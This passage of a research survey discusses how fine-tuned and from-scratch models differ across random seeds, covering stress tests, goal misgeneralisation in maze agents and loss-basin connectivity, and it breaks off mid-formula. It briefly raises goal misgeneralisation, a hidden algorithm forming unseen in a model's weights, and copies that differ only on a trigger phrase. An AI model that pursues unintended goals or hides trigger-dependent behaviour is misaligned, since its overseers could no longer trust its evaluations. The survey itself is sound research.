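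D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen stress tests on their 100 sentence-inference copies, with disturbances such as spelling errors, irrelevant negations and misleading word overlap. The copies' scores on different tests were mostly only weakly correlated, except when the tests targeted the same weakness. As with Jordan's image classifiers, no single test could rank these copies or sort them into kinds.

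### Image models

In two image experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard classifier from scratch 50 times and fine-tuned a larger one 30 times from a single pretrained model. The fine-tuned runs used three different distributions for the new layer's initial weights, so not all of their variation comes from the seed.

| Test images | 50 models trained from scratch: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | 30 fine-tuned models: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
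|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in odd positions and settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Fine-tuned copies that started from the same weights still varied, and on low-contrast images they varied more than copies trained from scratch. On ordinary photographs, two fine-tuned copies gave different answers 6.4% of the time, compared with 16.0% for two models trained from scratch. The shared starting weights may not explain this lower disagreement, because the fine-tuned model was also bigger and more accurate, and accurate models have fewer errors on which to differ.

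Experiments on medical images used smaller samples and gave weaker evidence. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a detector of diabetic eye disease ten times and tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the difference was larger than the smaller number of images would explain (p = 0.007). They also fine-tuned a classifier of skin conditions ten times. Its accuracy varied between copies within each skin type, but the variation was larger than sampling noise would easily produce for only one type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. In a further experiment, on predicting kidney injury from health records, they combined five seeds with three network designs, so the 15 models differ in design as well as seed.

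Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found a sharper division between seeds in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They fine-tuned image models to say whether two objects in a picture are the same or different, then tested them on other kinds of object. Their best model started from CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, and was fine-tuned only on pairs of random squiggles. Across five seeds, its median accuracy was at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real objects, but one of the five copies did substantially worse on all three. A second CLIP model, with a different architecture and fine-tuned on handwritten characters, showed a similar split, with two of its five copies doing worse than the rest.

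According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the only randomness in these runs was in how the training images were grouped into batches, because the starting weights were pretrained. They conclude that the order of examples determines whether a model learns the general solution. But each model also had a new output layer, whose initial weights normally depend on the seed, so the conclusion holds only if those weights were the same in every run.

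The gap is unlikely to be measurement noise, because the same copies did worse on three different sets of images. But five copies of each model are too few to show how common weak copies are. With one weak copy in five, the 95% confidence interval for their share is about 0.5% to 72%, and with two in five it is 5% to 85%. These two models were also the only ones among eight combinations of architecture and training set with a gap on all three tests. With five runs of each combination, a few gaps will appear by chance.

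### Runs that fail at the task itself

Two peaks can also appear because some runs don't learn the task. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, varying the data order and the initial weights of the output layer, which held only 0.0006% of the model's weights. Three tasks had 625 runs each, from every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders, and the fourth had 225, from 15 of each. Scores formed two clear peaks on two of the smaller datasets, one for recognising paraphrases and one for recognising implications. Runs in the lower peak had diverged during training and did about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer.

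This design also shows how initial weights and data order combine to affect scores. On the paraphrase task, the standard deviation of scores was 0.061 over all runs. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initial weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Fixing the initial weights therefore removes roughly 10% of the variance, and fixing the data order removes roughly 6%. The rest comes from the particular combination of the two or from other randomness in training. Yang and Park saw something similar in pretraining, where neither a seed's initial weights nor its data order kept its advantage when recombined with those of other seeds.

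Dodge and colleagues nevertheless argue that some seeds are better than others. For each task, they compared the best and worst initial weights, and the best and worst data orders, and found a significant difference in all eight comparisons. But they chose the extremes after seeing the results, and 25 seeds allow 300 possible pairs. After a strict correction for this selection, only two of the eight differences remain significant. Better evidence for their claim is that one set of initial weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

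A newer model can fail in more than one way. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to pick the right software function for a healthcare request. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several forms of knowledge distillation, in which a small model also learns from the outputs of a larger one. With one form of distillation, copies trained with five different seeds scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. The low-scoring copies still named real functions but confused related ones, such as those for returning equipment and listing it. With another form, one of three copies scored 0.9%. It wrote plausible reasoning, then almost always stopped before naming any function.

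Sumit and colleagues describe the scores as two groups, collapsed runs and normal ones. The five scores above don't support that well, because one of them, 62.2%, is about 20 points below ordinary fine-tuning and 13 points above the nearest collapsed run. Stopping before the answer is more convincing as a separate kind, because it is a different behaviour and not just a lower score. But a developer would notice either failure on the task's own test and discard the copy, so failed runs increase the number of training outcomes but not the number of dispositions among copies that work.

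### Maze agents with an ambiguous goal

The largest experiment on goals used agents trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. In earlier work by Di Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Going to yellow things and going to lines earned the same reward, so training did not determine which goal the agent would learn. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

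Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, in pure colours. This cut the computing time for one run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

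They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference. They also recorded how many steps each agent took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one 96, which let them distinguish an agent with an unusual goal from one that was lost.

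The first 100 agents differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most went for the gem and a few had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Nearly all remained competent. Someone who saw only the second test might have concluded that some seeds produce agents that choose by shape and others produce agents that choose by colour.

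Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose a simpler cause. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so the yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it through either. A green line appears only in the green grid, so an agent that relies on the red grid has only the yellow gem to aim for. In the green grid, the gem and the line are equally bright, and the line has the shape from training. The agent's apparent choice between colour and shape may therefore depend on which grid it happened to use.

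To test this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, because the original backgrounds contained more of some colours than others. Red and green lines now gave similar results. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that rely on the green grid can't detect the red line, so they should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to it. The two preferences were correlated across agents, with an R² of 0.56.

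That leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which appears only in the red grid, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training target in the red grid, so the agents should have chosen it, but they split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why. They suggest elsewhere that these agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might lead some of them to avoid it, but nobody has tested this.

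In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained other maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, and found that shape usually influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Which feature has more influence evidently depends on the environment and the network. Brown and Young varied the training goals across more than 100 procedures but ran each procedure only once, so a single agent's preferences could be an accident of its seed, although patterns that recur across many procedures are unlikely to be.

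Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched for rare agents. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had a single primary colour. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so these agents' behaviour was not a measurement error, although a search through so many measurements will always turn up something extreme. Finding one agent of a given kind among 512 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005% to 1.1% for how often that kind occurs.

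### Averages that hide two peaks

Zhao and colleagues found the most clearly separate dispositions in small language models they trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can bark will sleep" should become "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" A model gets this right if it moves the main auxiliary verb, but produces "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" if it moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The training questions fitted both rules, and other sentences in the data contained hints of one rule or the other. On test sentences where the rules give different questions, a model that always follows the main-verb rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the first-verb rule scores 0%.

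The researchers trained models from 80 random seeds for each setting. When 90% of the hints favoured the main-verb rule, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The dip test confirmed more than one peak in both accuracy and loss. Even when all the hints favoured the main-verb rule, some models still learned the first-verb rule. Three-layer models had a single peak around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

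An average over seeds can't distinguish these cases. If 70% of six-layer models scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their average would be 70%, the same as for a group of three-layer models that all apply the rules inconsistently. In general, the average is

mean = q × s + (1 − q) × f,

where q is the share of runs that succeed, s is the average score of successful runs and f is the average score of failed ones. A rise in the mean could come from more runs succeeding or from successful runs getting better.

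Zhao and colleagues use variation between seeds to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained models of several sizes, with 200 seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped once success became more common than failure. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average performance fell over part of the range as models got wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did no worse.

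Because an addition counts as correct only if every digit is right, the researchers also checked the result with a continuous error,

error = average over test sums of the largest loss on any single token.

This score also formed two clusters. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and the two groups appeared abruptly at three layers. Whether the same procedure produces one kind of model or two can therefore depend on the model's size. When a run acquires such an ability is also partly random.

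### Discrete kinds, broad spreads and rare outliers

| Study | Starting point | Runs | What varied | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | One base model | 100 | Reliance on word overlap | Broad spread |
| D'Amour and colleagues, sentence similarity | Five base models | 20 per base model | Reliance on gender | Broad spread |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | One base model per architecture | 5 per setting | Same-different judgements on new kinds of object | Two groups in two settings |
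| Dodge and colleagues | One base model | 225 or 625 per task | Score on the trained task | Two groups on two tasks, one of them failed runs |
| Zhao and colleagues, question formation | From scratch | 80 per setting | Grammatical rule | Two kinds in larger models |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | From scratch | 100 or 512 per setting | Preferred object | Opposite preferences with many agents in between, and rare outliers |

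The best evidence for discrete dispositions comes from models trained from scratch. Among fine-tuned copies that had all learned their task, only the same-different models show any sign of separate groups, and those had five runs per setting. The large fine-tuning experiments on BERT produced broad spreads rather than separate groups, so the number of dispositions there depends on where one sets the threshold.

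The tasks differed as well as the training methods, so it is too early to conclude that fine-tuning produces a spread of behavior and training from scratch produces distinct kinds. Zhao and colleagues used an artificial language in which two complete rules fitted the training questions, and every test sentence depended on which rule a model had learned. The BERT copies learned from ordinary English, where a model can rely on word overlap for some constructions and on grammar for others. Separating the effect of the task from that of the training method would require fine-tuning many copies of one base model on a task with exactly two solutions.

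Fine-tuning experiments have also been too small to rule out rare outliers. One agent in 512 preferred the white gem, and an outcome that rare has only about an 18% chance of appearing in 100 runs. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies could easily have missed a kind of model that a developer would see after a few hundred more runs.

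## Basins in weight space and what they say about behaviour

The 100 BERT copies from McCoy and colleagues scored across a broad range on sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, with no obvious gap dividing them into kinds. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the weights of the same copies and found two groups. Such groups would be useful for counting dispositions because a researcher could find them without guessing which behaviour to test. But they help only if a model's group predicts how it behaves.

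### Barriers on the line between two models

A model's weights form one long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. A researcher can mix two models with the same architecture, θ_A and θ_B, by taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B.

As α rises from 0 to 1, θ(α) moves in a straight line from model B to model A. Every point on the line is a complete model with a loss L of its own. The barrier height is the largest amount by which that loss exceeds the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

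BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

Suppose two copies have losses of 0.30 and 0.34, and the loss along the straight line between their weights peaks at 0.62 halfway. The average loss of the two copies is 0.32, so the barrier at the midpoint is 0.30. Averaging their weights has produced a model with nearly twice their average loss. If the barrier were close to zero, the two copies would share a basin.

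Barrier height misses some hills. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier height is 0, yet a ridge runs through the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over β and γ of BH(θ(β), θ(γ)), with β and γ between 0 and 1.

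In the example, the stretch from the second point to the fourth has a loss of 0.20 at both ends and 0.30 in the middle, so the convexity gap is 0.10.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so the number of basins depends on how large a rise in loss the researcher tolerates and which data they use to compute the loss. Comparing models in pairs can also mislead, because the loss may stay low between each pair of three models but rise when all three are averaged. Juneja and colleagues therefore define a basin as a set of models for which the loss of every weighted average stays within a tolerance ε of the models' averaged losses. However, they form their clusters by comparing pairs.

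### Curved paths, straight paths and a shared start

In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues showed that two trained networks can generally be joined by a curved path of almost constant loss, although the straight line between them often crosses a region of high loss. If any low-loss path were enough to put two networks in the same basin, most training procedures would have a single basin. Requiring the straight line to have low loss is a stricter test, which can put networks joined by a curved path in different basins.

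In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that straight low-loss lines join networks that share the early part of a training run and then train separately. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two settings in which straight connections are common: when the networks share early training, and when researchers first rearrange one network's neurons to match the other's.

In 2020, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share a basin, while networks trained from scratch had loss barriers between them even when they started from identical random weights. Fine-tuned copies of a base model share all of its pretraining, so one could reasonably expect them to end up in the same basin.

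### Two basins among fine-tuned BERT models

Juneja and colleagues tested that expectation on three language tasks, starting from the same pretrained BERT. For sentence inference, they used McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies, fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset. They also fine-tuned 100 copies on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and 48 copies on CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences from linguistics papers.

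The first comparison used the five MNLI copies that did best and the five that did worst on the HANS pairs that share all their words. Two copies from the same set were well connected. Along lines between copies from different sets, the loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose to a clear barrier, but the loss on HANS had no matching peak.

Next they computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 copies, using 512 ordinary examples and measuring the loss at steps of one tenth along the line between the two copies. Spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups items by their pairwise distances, divided the copies into a large cluster and a small one of 12. Clustering can divide even data that has no real groups, but the grid of pairwise gaps also contains visible blocks of well-connected copies, which are better evidence that the groups exist. The clusters on all three tasks compare as follows.

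| Test | Larger cluster: mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS word overlap, where the shortcut fails (accuracy) | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP, ordinary questions (F1 score) | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP-style questions with rearranged words (F1 score) | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
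| CoLA, sentences from the same papers (correlation with the labels) | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one copy) |
| CoLA, sentences from other papers (correlation with the labels) | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one copy) |

Copies in the small MNLI cluster nearly always mistook word overlap for entailment, and the best of the 12 scored only about 16%. But they tended to do better on another part of HANS, in which the second sentence is a grammatical unit of the first, as in "If the pilot slept, the nurse drove" followed by "The pilot slept". Juneja and colleagues suspect that models avoid wrongly inferring the second sentence when they have not learned to recognise such units. They conclude that copies in the large basin use sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while copies in the small basin treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

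The division into two basins accounts for about 29% of the variance in word-overlap scores, given clusters of 88 and 12 copies and the means and spreads in the table. The remaining variance is within the clusters, nearly all of it in the large one. The division is compatible with the broad spread that McCoy and colleagues observed, because the 12 copies are in the lower tail of that spread and probably overlap with the weakest copies from the large basin.

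The QQP clusters also predicted performance on questions with rearranged words, but the difference was small, at 2.4 standard deviations of the larger cluster compared with 7 on ordinary questions. Sensitivity to word order may therefore be the wrong description of how the two clusters differ, as Juneja and colleagues acknowledge. On CoLA, a single copy accounted for every large gap and outperformed all the others on sentences from unfamiliar papers. With one such copy in 48, the 95% confidence interval for how often they occur is about 0.05% to 11%.

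The researchers also compared the QQP copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one as training continued, while copies near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. More training would therefore probably not have moved the central copies of the weaker cluster into the larger one. This pattern resembles the stable clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger described.

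Some evidence suggests that the copies differ gradually rather than falling into two sharply separate kinds. Copies in the better MNLI cluster that lay closer to the boundary behaved a little more like those on the other side. Plain distance between weights also predicted HANS scores very well. In the extreme case, all the copies might lie around the rim of one round hill, with a higher barrier between copies that are further apart. Juneja and colleagues found that distance and barrier were related differently within clusters than between them, which counts against a single hill, but they saw no stark division.

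Models within a basin can also behave better than any that training produced there. Along the line in weight space between two copies that relied on word overlap, loss on HANS fell well below its value at either end, although accuracy did not always improve.

### From a barrier to a difference in mechanism

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) proposed a general reason why barriers and behaviour might be related. They treat an image as the product of independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes only one factor. A model is invariant to an intervention that does not raise its loss, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A model that recognises ships by their shape and one that recognises them by the surrounding water are therefore dissimilar, even if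 both label every ordinary photograph correctly.

To create dissimilar models, the researchers added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that revealed the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers moved it at random, while networks trained without the box were unaffected. A curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but no straight path did, even after the researchers rearranged the neurons.

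Lubana and colleagues claim that two models use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after allowing for rearrangements that leave a network's function unchanged. This doesn't imply the converse, that models with different mechanisms always have a loss barrier between them. The box experiment is evidence about the converse, because its networks used different mechanisms and had barriers between them. But those networks were deliberately trained on different data, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the seed would have the same effect.

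Two copies can differ in disposition without a barrier between them, because a barrier depends on the data used to measure the loss. The copies might differ only in a few weights that have no effect unless a certain phrase appears in the prompt. If the data never contain that phrase, the loss is the same along the whole line between the copies, yet one might refuse requests with the phrase while the other complies. Dispositions on other unfamiliar inputs can differ in the same way. Barriers on ordinary data can therefore reveal a difference in disposition only if the copies also handle ordinary inputs somewhat differently, as the MNLI copies apparently did.

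A curved low-loss path is even weaker evidence that the models along it generalise alike. When Juneja and colleagues built one between MNLI copies from different clusters, the ordinary loss stayed almost constant, but the HANS loss rose to a peak partway along. The low-loss region evidently contains many models that generalise badly, including some on the path between two trained copies.

### Barriers between models that behave identically

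Two networks can have a barrier between them and still compute the same function. For example, a network with one input x might have two hidden neurons, each of which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The first neuron's input and output weights are both 1, and the second's are both −1, so the network always outputs x. Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights, gives a second network with the same output. But averaging the two networks sets all four weights to zero, so the network halfway between them outputs 0 for every input.

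Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most barriers between separately trained networks come from differences in neuron order, and that reordering one network's neurons would nearly remove the barrier if the networks were wide enough. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments supported this for several kinds of network, but that the networks had to be very wide. ResNet-20, a standard image network, had to be 32 times its normal width before reordering reduced the barrier enough.

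Attention layers, which language models use to relate words to one another, can keep the same function under more weight changes than reordering neurons. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that part of each layer depends only on the product of two matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse changes the weights but not the function. A method that corrects only for the order of neurons can therefore leave a barrier between two transformers that behave identically. Rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use to track word order, rules out most of these matrix changes because it puts a rotation between two of the matrices.

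Fine-tuned copies start from the same weights, so their neurons are unlikely to swap roles and reordering is less of a concern. Juneja and colleagues checked this by running a matching algorithm on their BERT copies. The neurons already corresponded without reordering, so the two MNLI basins are probably not an artefact of neuron order, though the researchers note that the algorithm may have missed a better reordering.

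A straight low-loss path can also connect networks that do not share an internal solution. Ito and colleagues trained very wide image networks from different seeds and averaged their weights without reordering the units. The averaged networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. After the researchers corrected the averaged network's confidence, the loss barrier nearly vanished too, falling to 0.087 for a ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width.

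Ito and colleagues traced the result to how little the two sets of weights interact in a very wide network. Each set has almost no effect on the signals the other produces, so the averaged network acts like two networks running side by side with their outputs combined. Two models with different dispositions might also connect in this way, though the study did not test this. Ordinary fine-tuned copies are a different case, because they inherit nearly all their internal signals from the same base model.

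### The argument from grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in performance on new examples. In a well-known case, a small network learns to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. It first memorises the training sums, and only much later gets new sums right. A natural explanation is that the network stays in a basin where it memorises until training happens to move it into a basin where it computes the sums.

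The essay *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues that a network in one visible basin can be implementing more than one algorithm. It draws on work by Nanda and colleagues, who analysed a network that relied on memorised answers before switching to addition, a delayed change known as grokking. They found that the circuits for addition start to form almost at the beginning of training. For most of the run, the weights implement both methods, but memorisation determines nearly all of the output. The visible basin therefore corresponds only to the method that currently dominates. If that is true of larger models, a model could look settled in a harmless basin while a different algorithm slowly forms in the same weights. The essay treats this extension as uncertain, since the networks that grok have far more weights than their small tasks need.

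One reader replied that, in more realistic settings, models in the same basin had been found to generalise alike. Another pointed out that those findings concern only straight paths between models in weight space. A third defended the link between basins and algorithms by defining basins more strictly, so that two networks share one only if they have the same internal circuits up to symmetry. By that definition, a network passes through dozens of basins as it groks. The link then holds by definition, but measuring loss barriers can no longer establish which basin a model is in.

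In the discussion, a reader also doubted the proof by Lubana and colleagues that curved paths join networks with different mechanisms. The reader later accepted it, but only for networks in which one layer has two hidden neurons for every training example, which is unrealistic for large datasets. Experiments do find curved paths, however. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports one between independently trained networks from a grokking task, with training loss below 0.0015 along its whole length.

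The objection weakens forecasts made midway through training more than it weakens comparisons of finished copies. The MNLI basins predicted behaviour that Juneja and colleagues then measured, whatever else the weights contained. But if copies can gradually develop a second method unnoticed, a copy that shares a basin with the others midway through training may still diverge from them later.

### Longer pretraining and more uniform copies

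In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk argues that the amount of pretraining affects how similar fine-tuned copies are. After a short pretraining, many combinations of features serve the new task about equally well, and different runs end up using different ones, whereas after a long pretraining, one set of features is clearly better and every run ends up using it. In the loss landscape, the model with long pretraining already lies deep in a basin that also suits the new task, so its fine-tuned copies stay there.

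Kirk's clearest evidence is a contrast between BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but much longer pretraining. In an appendix by Juneja and colleagues, fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa formed no clear clusters, but the loss barriers between them were on a similar scale to those between BERT copies. Kirk takes the appendix to show that straight low-loss lines join the RoBERTa copies, which is more than it supports. Large barriers without clusters could even mean that most copies occupy their own basins, the reverse of Kirk's conclusion. RoBERTa copies did score better on HANS, so longer pretraining may have improved their behaviour without bringing their weights together.

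Other evidence fits the argument better. Kirk cites work that successfully averaged the weights of several fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which would be unlikely to work if high barriers lay between them. In another study, copies trained from later pretraining checkpoints of RoBERTa were better connected, though the researchers trained only one pair of models per experiment. Kirk calls the argument speculative and says it took about two hours to write.

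In a later student project at Stanford, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*, Thaman fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa on a tenth of the MNLI and QQP data, using two seeds for each model. The convexity gap between the two seeds shrank during fine-tuning in every case. On MNLI it fell by 0.494 for BERT, 0.600 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.601 for the larger one. Thaman concludes that more pretraining produces better-connected copies.

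The numbers don't establish that, because the tables contain only the size of the fall, and a larger fall could reflect a larger initial gap. It is also unclear where the falls are measured from. Before fine-tuning, two BERT copies differ only in their new output layer, and the loss is a convex function of that layer's weights, so the convexity gap between them must be zero. The falls are presumably measured from a checkpoint some way into training. The smaller RoBERTa's lead over BERT might also be due to chance, since there is only one pair of copies per model.

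Kirk's prediction for large language models is also dated. It was based on models such as GPT-3, which saw their data only once and, like BERT, stopped training far from convergence. Kirk expected more consistent results from models such as LLaMA, which are trained on more data relative to their size.

The number of basins depends on the fine-tuning procedure as well as on pretraining. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again in two steps, training only the output layer first and then the whole network, the barriers became much smaller and the strong clustering disappeared. Presumably all the runs learned nearly the same output layer in the first step, so they started the second step with nearly the same weights.

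Learning rate and batch size have a less straightforward effect. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combined them into one measure of the randomness in training,

noise = η / (B(1 − μ)),

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and μ is the momentum, which controls how strongly past steps influence the next one. They then averaged pairs of trained networks. Averaging helped most at a moderate noise level and did little when the noise was very low or very high. In one image experiment, a learning rate of 0.2 gave averaged networks a median advantage of 1.2 percentage points over single ones, compared with 0.2 points at a learning rate of 0.01. The single networks had similar accuracy in both cases, about 75%, so their scores gave no hint of how compatible their weights were.

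### Adapters on recent language models

Later research on barriers has used language models with billions of parameters, mostly with adapters and far fewer seeds than the 100 BERT copies. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained low-rank adapters on three sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each adapter for one of five areas: mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual text or safety. The average barrier between adapters grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, even after five times the number of steps that gave the best validation loss.

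One suggestion is that the adapters' low rank keeps them in the base model's basin. Whether a loss barrier of 0.35 counts as staying in one basin depends on the tolerance chosen. If the loss is in the usual units, natural logarithms per token, a rise of that size makes the correct next token about 30% less likely on average. The adapters were trained on different data, so these barriers don't measure the effect of the seed. Copies trained on the same data would probably lie closer together, but the experiment doesn't test that.

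Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) did vary only the seed, and found clear barriers between adapters. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, repeating the experiment eight times per dataset. The training loss peaked about halfway along the straight lines between independently trained adapters. Curved paths between the same adapters had lower peaks, and training the end points together with the curve largely avoided them.

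These barriers may owe something to how an adapter stores its update. The model uses only the product BA, but Dold and colleagues interpolated A and B separately. Halfway between two adapters, the product is

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

Averaging the A and B matrices of two copies separately leaves each copy's own update at a quarter of its strength and adds two cross terms that neither run trained. Averaging the products would keep each update at half strength and add no cross terms. In an extreme case, one adapter is the other with the signs of both A and B flipped. The two have the same product and behave identically, but halfway between them A and B are both zero, which restores the base model. An experiment that averaged the products would show how much of the barrier reflects a real difference between the copies.

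Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, used a simpler adapter that avoids this ambiguity. Their shift adapter adds one vector to the internal signals at each layer, the same for every input. They trained it to give 18 language models traits such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or writing in bullet points. They then moved in a straight line between adapters trained for the same trait from different seeds and measured how strongly the trait appeared along each line. In the median case across 369 such lines, covering ten traits, the weakest point between the ends kept 100% of the trained effect. Moving from a trained adapter towards a random vector of the same size lost the trait.

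The adapters often differed greatly. For one model, the vectors from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Gröger and colleagues also paired adapters that had learned the same language from different data, one from machine-translated answers and the other by imitating the model's response to an instruction. All 33 pairs connected across 11 models and three languages, and the median line kept at least 98% of the effect. The researchers conclude that the adapters that produce one behaviour form a single connected region.

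This is evidence that fine-tuning runs with different seeds can end in the same basin in a modern language model. However, Gröger and colleagues measured the behaviour the adapters were trained to produce, on which all copies should agree. The MNLI copies also agreed on their trained task but differed on HANS. Two pirate adapters could be perfectly connected in weight space and still differ in how readily they follow a harmful request.

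The same researchers also measured how these regions change over the training of OLMo-2-7B. At six stages, they took a flat slice through three independently trained adapters for each of ten behaviours and recorded the share of the slice that kept at least half the peak effect. That share rose only from 0.13 after 449 billion tokens of pretraining to 0.17 after about 3.9 trillion, then reached 0.40 in the released base model and 0.78 after supervised fine-tuning. If larger regions make fine-tuned copies more alike, the last stages of a model's training may matter more than the length of pretraining, which Kirk emphasised.

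## Counting minima with the Kac–Rice formula

Juneja and colleagues found their two groups of BERT copies by comparing 100 trained models in pairs. Statistical physicists can estimate how many minima a landscape has without training any models. They treat the landscape as a random function of many variables and calculate how many minima such functions have on average. A minimum is a point where every small step raises the loss, so one basin may contain many minima. The count is most informative when it is one, because the seed then doesn't affect where training ends, provided that every run reaches that minimum.

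### Points where the slope is zero

The main tool for counting minima is the Kac–Rice formula, named after the mathematicians Mark Kac and Stephen Rice. In 1943, Kac calculated the average number of real roots of a polynomial with random coefficients, as Pacco (2025) recounts in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*. For degree 100 and coefficients drawn from a bell curve, the average is only about 3.6. Physicists use the same method to count the points where a function's slope is zero, called stationary points (minima, maxima and, in several dimensions, saddles).

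For a function f of one variable, the number of stationary points between a and b is

number = ∫ δ(f′(x)) |f″(x)| dx, for x from a to b.

Here f′ is the slope, f″ is the curvature, and δ is an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of 1. Near a stationary point, the slope passes through zero at a rate of f″, so the spike has an area of 1/|f″| when measured along x. Multiplying by |f″| restores the area to 1, and each stationary point adds exactly 1 to the total. If f is random, averaging both sides gives the Kac–Rice formula:

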